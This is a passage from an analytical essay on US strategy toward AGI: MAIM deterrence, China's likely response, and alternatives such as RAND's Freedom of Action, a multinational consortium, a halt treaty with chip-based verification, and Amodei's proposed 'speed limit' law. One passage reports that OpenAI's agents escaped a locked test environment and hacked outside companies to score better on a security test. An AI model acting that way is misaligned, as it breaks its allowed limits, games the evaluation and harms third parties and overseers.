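2. **Covert sabotage.** Hackers or insiders corrupt the training data, damage the model or make chips fail more often. Large training runs go wrong for innocent reasons too, so the builders might not realize that anyone had attacked them.
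3. **Open cyberattack.** Hackers delete code or shut down the cooling system or a nearby power plant.
4. **Physical attack.** Missiles or saboteurs destroy data centers or the plants that power them.
5. **Wider hostilities.** The rival attacks many data centers at once or threatens targets unrelated to AI.

The precedent for covert sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. Harris and Harris found that a $20,000 attack could disable a $2 billion data center, which suggests that even physical sabotage might not require a missile.

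MAIM would be stable only under certain conditions, and most of them don't exist yet:

- Each side has to know what the other will do at each step, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data center for the start of a war.
- Each needs good enough spies and hackers to find a dangerous project and disable it.
- Both have to stay vulnerable. In 1972 the superpowers agreed to limit missile defenses for this reason, and Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar understanding not to fortify data centers.
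- Everyone needs a way to tell a bid for superintelligence from ordinary AI services. Inspectors could help, and they might themselves be AI systems that reported only whether a site was following the rules.
- Data centers should be far from cities, so that an attack wouldn't kill many people.
- Chips have to stay out of the hands of terrorists and reckless governments, which threats may not deter.

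### Where MAIM could fail

The most common criticism of MAIM is that nobody knows where the red lines are. Satellites can detect a nuclear launch, but AI improves gradually, and a government that waited for certainty would probably wait too long. The closest thing to a red line in *Superintelligence Strategy* is fully automated AI research. But METR and Anthropic disagreed even about an early warning threshold, and Chinese intelligence officers would have less information than either organization. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in April 2025 that MAIM would need changes to meet the conditions for deterrence.

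The paper says governments should discuss the escalation ladder in advance and use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. This would help, but they would still have to agree on what counts as a dangerous project, and a country that expects to reach AGI first has little reason to agree.

Sabotage might also fail, as Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in their April 2025 critique, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Destroying a data center doesn't destroy the model if there is a copy of the weights elsewhere. A project could spread its training over many sites, or find a method that needs fewer chips. The Horinger study shows that outsiders can find a large data center from space, but cooling units on a roof don't reveal what the chips are doing. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that AI inspectors might still work when development needs less centralized computing, and that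 a rival could threaten something else the builder values. Such a threat would be close to ordinary military deterrence and carry the same dangers.

The third problem is escalation. The attacker may intend a limited strike, but the victim decides how to respond, and an American president who had just lost a data center worth tens of billions of dollars might not treat it as limited. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend cyberattacks because they are quieter, but a threat can't deter anyone if nobody notices it.

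History offers only mixed support. Countries have attacked weapons programs several times, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981, but their targets didn't have nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate how far governments will go by pointing out that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. But the United States sounded out the Soviet Union in 1963, got no help, and didn't attack. Both superpowers had a strong motive and more than enough weapons to stop a much weaker rival, but neither did, and China tested its bomb in 1964.

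Hendrycks and colleagues also claim that MAIM is already the norm and that companies had several "AI Manhattan Projects" under way by 2025. There is no public evidence that a rival state has disabled one since then. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that the projects weren't close enough to superintelligence, or that the sabotage was too well hidden to notice. Either answer may be true, but both make the theory hard to test.

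Relying on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to keep the peace would be unwise. The theory's narrower claim, that a large and visible project invites sabotage, is much more plausible. Anyone planning such a project should expect failed training runs, compromised staff and delays whose causes nobody can prove.

### Would China compete anyway?

Supporters of a national project reply that China will compete whatever the United States does. Its labs want AGI, its government wants to lead the world in AI by 2030, and its companies have smuggled chips and copied American models even without an American Manhattan Project. On this view, American restraint would only give China time to catch up.

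The reply is mostly true, since China will certainly compete in AI. But it doesn't settle how much faster and more dangerously China would compete if the United States declared a race than if it didn't. A country can build chips and sell chatbots for decades without moving its best researchers into a closed government project.

There is a little evidence on how China reacts. US restrictions on chip exports in October 2022 did real harm to China, and Beijing responded by putting far more money into making its own chips. It did nothing comparable in public after the Commission's proposal in November 2024, or after Trump compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project a year later. Perhaps words alone don't provoke China, or perhaps its officials noticed that Congress hadn't funded anything. A funded project that pooled American chips would be much harder for China to ignore.

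A Chinese crash program would probably leave traces, even if its purpose were secret.

| Sign | What a crash program would look like | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | Orders from the top to reach AGI by a certain date | Dates for spreading AI through the economy, none known for AGI |
| Computing power | The state moves chips from several companies to one project | Chips spread over many sites and owners |
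| Money | A budget for training frontier models | Large funds for chips and industry, total unknown |
| Openness | Leading labs stop publishing and releasing weights | Labs still promote open-weight models |
| Researchers | Well-known scientists disappear from public life | Some limits: in early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States |

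If several of these changed within a few months, the claim that China was racing would be much stronger. Changes right after an American announcement would support the critics, because they would suggest that the announcement was the cause. If the changes came before any such announcement, supporters could fairly say that restraint had failed.

Some of the best evidence would be secret, such as intercepted messages about a merger of the labs. American intelligence agencies may already have it. Congress could ask them for a formal assessment of China's work on AGI, with a public summary. The assessment would cost almost nothing compared with a crash program, and it would test the belief that the whole case for such a program depends on.

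## What do critics propose instead?

Most critics of a national AGI project accept that a rival might reach AGI first. To deal with that danger, they propose preparing for several futures at once, building AGI jointly with other countries, agreeing with China to slow down or stop, or slowing American labs through national law. Each gets harder if China refuses to cooperate, and so far no law or treaty requires any of them.

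### Keeping options open

RAND published the most flexible alternative in September 2026, in *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence*. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, RAND thinks too little is known about the next few years to justify betting on a single plan. Its "Freedom of Action" strategy would have the United States spend money now on things that would be useful in many different futures:

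- research on AI safety, and tools that keep people in charge
- ways to see what frontier AI can do and where the computing power is, at home and abroad
- technology for verifying an international agreement, in case there is ever one to verify
- military and intelligence agencies that can cope with advanced AI and use it
- emergency plans, and better information for officials and the public

RAND names five uncertainties that should decide which strategy the country eventually chooses.

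| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is dangerous AI close? | Buy time and build defenses | Faster development looks better |
| Can people and advanced AI coexist stably? | Building and using it looks better | Restrain or suppress development |
| Can countries agree to hold back? | Cooperation becomes possible | Only coercion could hold them back |
| Can one country gain a decisive advantage? | Acting alone may make sense | Nobody can dictate terms to the world |
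| Can technology controls stop a rival's program? | The US could halt its own work and suppress foreign programs | Rivals can carry on while others hold back |

A national AGI project comes closest to a strategy that RAND calls "Dominance", in which the United States leads and suppresses everyone else. RAND doesn't rule this strategy out, but it would make sense only if a decisive advantage were possible and the United States could keep it. No one yet knows whether either condition holds.

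Freedom of Action does not depend on China's cooperation. Better intelligence would warn Washington earlier if China started a secret crash program, and the United States could still decide to race. Its weak point is timing, because in Gan's scenario the leading lab covers the second half of the distance to superhuman research in three months, less time than Congress often takes to pass a budget. A strategy of waiting for better evidence needs a rule for when to stop waiting, and Clark's summary mentions none. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, stresses the cost instead, comparing current American policy to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

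RAND researchers had made similar proposals in the preceding months. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) proposed a security arrangement that would keep competing countries stable while people learned to live with AI. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) proposed that the United States become more resilient and learn to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it. Their strategy is a good response if China gets AGI first and gains a moderate military advantage from it, but it would fail if the advantage were decisive.

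### A shared project

In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would end the race by making one highly secure laboratory the only place in the world where advanced AI could legally be developed. Member countries would jointly support the laboratory and share the benefits. Companies could still build narrow systems, such as one that reads X-rays.

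The three authors set aside the question of how to get governments to agree, so they don't really explain what to do if China refuses to join. China would also be a difficult member, because its scientists would learn American methods and could take them home if Beijing withdrew. But if the consortium excluded China, a rich alliance would be building AGI without it, and Beijing would have much the same reasons to race or sabotage the consortium as it would a purely American project.

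RAND's list of possible strategies includes a later version called "Co-Development", a US-led consortium that includes China, with pooled computing power and monitoring. Miotti returned to the idea in *A Narrow Path* (2024), which combines an international laboratory with a 20-year ban on superintelligence.

An AGI consortium would resemble a plan the United States proposed for the atomic bomb. In June 1946 its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed that a United Nations authority own or control all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its bombs once the authority was running and its inspections worked. The Soviet Union, which was building its own bomb, wanted the American bombs destroyed first, and the talks failed. A consortium would face the same dispute over who gives up what first, with the added difficulty that a copy of the model weights is much easier to hide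 than a bomb factory.

Even a consortium that everyone joined would have the dangers of a monopoly, and twenty governments might take a long time to agree on an emergency stop.

### An agreed halt

Barnett and Scher consider a national project unacceptably dangerous. They want governments to first build an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technology to stop dangerous AI work anywhere, and then use it to halt frontier development.

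*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) is a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, about one-twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4. It would also outlaw research that led toward superintelligence or made violations harder to detect. People could keep using today's AI products.

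Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark, would set the limit a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷ calculations. He wants companies to keep building powerful tools but not systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once, and he would make developers strictly liable for the harm such systems cause. His limit is still restrictive, since SpaceX's Colossus 2 data center could reach it in under four weeks with its chips running at 40 percent of their top speed.

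A halt only stops a rival from reaching AGI first if the rival halts too. The treaty depends on China as a co-leader, so this kind of treaty would be impossible if Beijing refused. Members could cut off chip supplies to smaller holdouts and, as a last resort, attack a forbidden project. Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the abilities, such as hacking, that are supposed to trigger a pause. Each country would also suspect the other of carrying on in secret.

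Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would be technically good enough if governments adopted it now, but they concede that the political will doesn't exist. In a 2025 version of the paper, they also accept that the treaty would give up the American lead and hurt industry and financial markets, and that inspections could leak secrets. They still prefer the treaty to a race. Readers who expect alignment to be fairly easy have little reason to agree.

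Some supporters of a halt have a fallback in case no global pause comes. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) discusses one in which the leading labs that take alignment seriously would pause together for as long as their joint lead allowed and use their very advanced models for alignment research. They would release a superintelligence just before a less careful competitor could. Alexander calls this plan dangerous, and it gives researchers only as many months as the labs are ahead, but it doesn't require China's agreement. He criticizes people who want labs to stop unilaterally without a plan for what happens if everyone else keeps going.

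### How inspectors would check a halt or a slowdown

Any agreement to limit AI would have to rely mostly on chips, because inspectors can count them. According to a research agenda on pacing AI that Clark summarizes, governments can track, tax or move chips because only one lab can use a chip at a time. They can't do that with algorithms or model weights.

A system of checks might work like this:

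1. **Count the chips as factories make them.** Only a few companies make the machines, memory and processors that advanced AI needs. Inspectors compare factory records with what each buyer declares.
2. **Move the chips to known sites.** Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored site. At 40 percent of top speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ calculations, so smaller clusters matter much less.
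3. **Check what the chips are doing.** Counting isn't enough for a large site. On the same assumption, the data center at Horinger could reach the treaty's limit in about nine hours. Inspectors could restrict the connections between groups of chips, so that each group could answer customers' questions but the groups couldn't train a large model together. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly save a fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors could then rerun random pieces of the declared work and see whether the fingerprints matched.
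4. **Look for hidden sites.** A large data center needs a lot of electricity and gives off a lot of heat. Satellites, power records, whistleblowers and spies could all help to find one.

Random checks can catch a fairly small violation. If 1 percent of the chips at a site had taken part in forbidden training and had records that showed it, inspectors who examined 300 randomly chosen chips would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). They would miss cheating at a site they didn't know about.

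Existing chips would be hard to count. Smugglers have brought many into China, and nobody has a complete list of who owns which. Huawei's chips come from Chinese factories, so counting them would require Chinese records and inspectors inside those factories.

Better algorithms are a bigger problem because they would weaken any fixed limit over time. In recent years, the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen roughly threefold a year. If that continued for four years, a training run at the limit could match one that uses 81 times as much computing power today. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban some research, although two people with a whiteboard are much harder to monitor than a data center.

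Countries have secretly violated arms treaties before. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, but the convention had no inspections, and the Soviets secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. Nuclear inspections have worked better, partly because enriching uranium takes large, unusual equipment that is hard to hide. AI training will be similarly hard to hide as long as it needs huge clusters. If it stops needing them, violations will be harder to detect, as they are with biological weapons.

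### A slowdown until 2040

AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, published in July 2026, would slow AI down without stopping it. Daniel Kokotajlo and five co-authors describe a future in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls the plan a wish list, unlike the team's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, which was a forecast.

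The proposal centers on a verified deal between the United States and China. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), co-author Thomas Larsen wants development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Kokotajlo argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that even with a slowdown, the economy might still double in size every year.

Plan A deals with cheating more realistically than the phrase "wish list" suggests. It proposes a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's computing power if the deal broke down. This resembles MAIM, but with a written agreement on where the red lines are.

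Public research would also reduce the reward for winning. If China and the United States knew the same methods, neither could gain a surprise lead through a secret idea. But a covert project could read everything the honest developers had learned and would only need enough hidden chips to use it. So Plan A depends on the chip count even more than a halt does, because a halt would produce less new research to copy.

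Ending a slowdown could also be dangerous. According to the research agenda that Clark summarizes, chips keep getting cheaper while development is on hold, so lifting the limits might produce a sudden jump in AI ability. The agenda calls for officials to decide in advance how they would judge whether a slowdown has succeeded or failed, and whether to lift the limits in stages.

### Slowing American labs by law

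The last alternative starts with domestic action and has the most support in the industry. On July 28, 2026, AI company employees published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories, who included senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI down if that became necessary. They were not yet asking for a slowdown.

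A week earlier, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to get a better score on a security test. OpenAI paused training. Altman then said the world might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI offered to help the government and other labs develop ways to pace development.

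Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that labs must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. Parekh reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, along with Elon Musk, agreed within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang objected.

On November 30, Amodei outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and it has five parts:

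- **Risk assessments** whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or use one internally, as well as before release.
- **Outside testing** by the government or licensed testers, with the power to block releases and internal training.
- **Evaluators inside the labs**, with access much like an employee's. Bank supervisors work in a similar way.
- **A speed limit.** A lab would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before it used a much stronger model to help build the next one.
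- **Thresholds** that a model couldn't cross until its safety and security had improved to match.

The speed limit targets the feedback loop in which AI builds better AI. During the wait, people and older models could continue the research, and the new model could work on safety. The law would therefore slow progress by less than the length of the wait.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter version. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days, and that it has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Meanwhile, it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. According to Parekh, it is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

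Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He says Amodei is offering to slow down to 85 when he should stop the car. Häggström supposes that once runaway self-improvement starts, it would take six more generations of models to reach the level of ability he fears. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months.

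Those longer waits would make a real difference to safety work, but they show how much the plan depends on China. Amodei says American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six full waits could use up that lead if they delayed progress by close to their full length and Chinese labs didn't slow down. The lead would probably shrink more slowly than that, because Chinese labs would have less to copy.

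If China won't cooperate, Amodei would tighten export controls so that it runs short of chips while American labs take more care. He also wants talks and welcomes a new hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents. He rejects a full pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The American Enterprise Institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) similarly argues that any American slowdown has to come with a serious effort to make China hold back too, and the hotline falls far short of that.

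Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that an industry has bent to its own advantage, according to Axios' December story *AI leaders beg*. The charge has some merit against the licensed testers and the risk assessments, since a challenger just behind the leaders would have to pay for them from much smaller revenues. It is weak against the speed limit, because the lab with the best model would lose the most by waiting to use it. A company can also benefit from a rule that the public needs. Congress could address the suspicion by having people outside the industry write the tests and choose the testers.

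The plan's weakest point may be that it needs a law. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, as Parekh notes, but Trump could still veto a bill, and his administration has preferred voluntary promises. Until a law passes, each lab will decide for itself how long it can wait.

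### Which of these could go with a national project?

Amodei's rules would be the easiest to apply to a government project. A project with no American competitors could wait 90 days between models and risk losing ground only to China. But his outline covers companies, so a government-run laboratory might fall outside it unless Congress included it. An outside tester would also need the power to block a project the president wanted, which would be hard to use if the president could fire the tester.

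Freedom of Action would be compatible with preparing for a project but not with an early sprint. Secure data centers, better intelligence on China and research on controlling AI would be useful whatever the government chose later. Merging the labs and announcing a race would be hard to reverse. If China started its own crash program in response, it would also be less likely to sign an agreement, so the United States would lose some of the options it was trying to keep.

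A national project could in theory become a shared one if Washington later invited other countries to join. MAGIC would rule out that path once it existed, because its members would have to give up their own projects. Plan A also rules out a secret, merged project, since it calls for public research and dozens of companies. A halt would rule out any project meant to build AGI.

Some supporters of a project would reply that the United States has to start racing before China will agree to stop. There is a precedent. The Nixon administration defended its Safeguard missile defense partly as a bargaining chip, and in 1972 the superpowers did agree to limit such defenses. But the same talks produced no limit on missiles with several warheads, which the United States was ahead in and didn't want to give up, and within a few years the Soviet Union had them as well.
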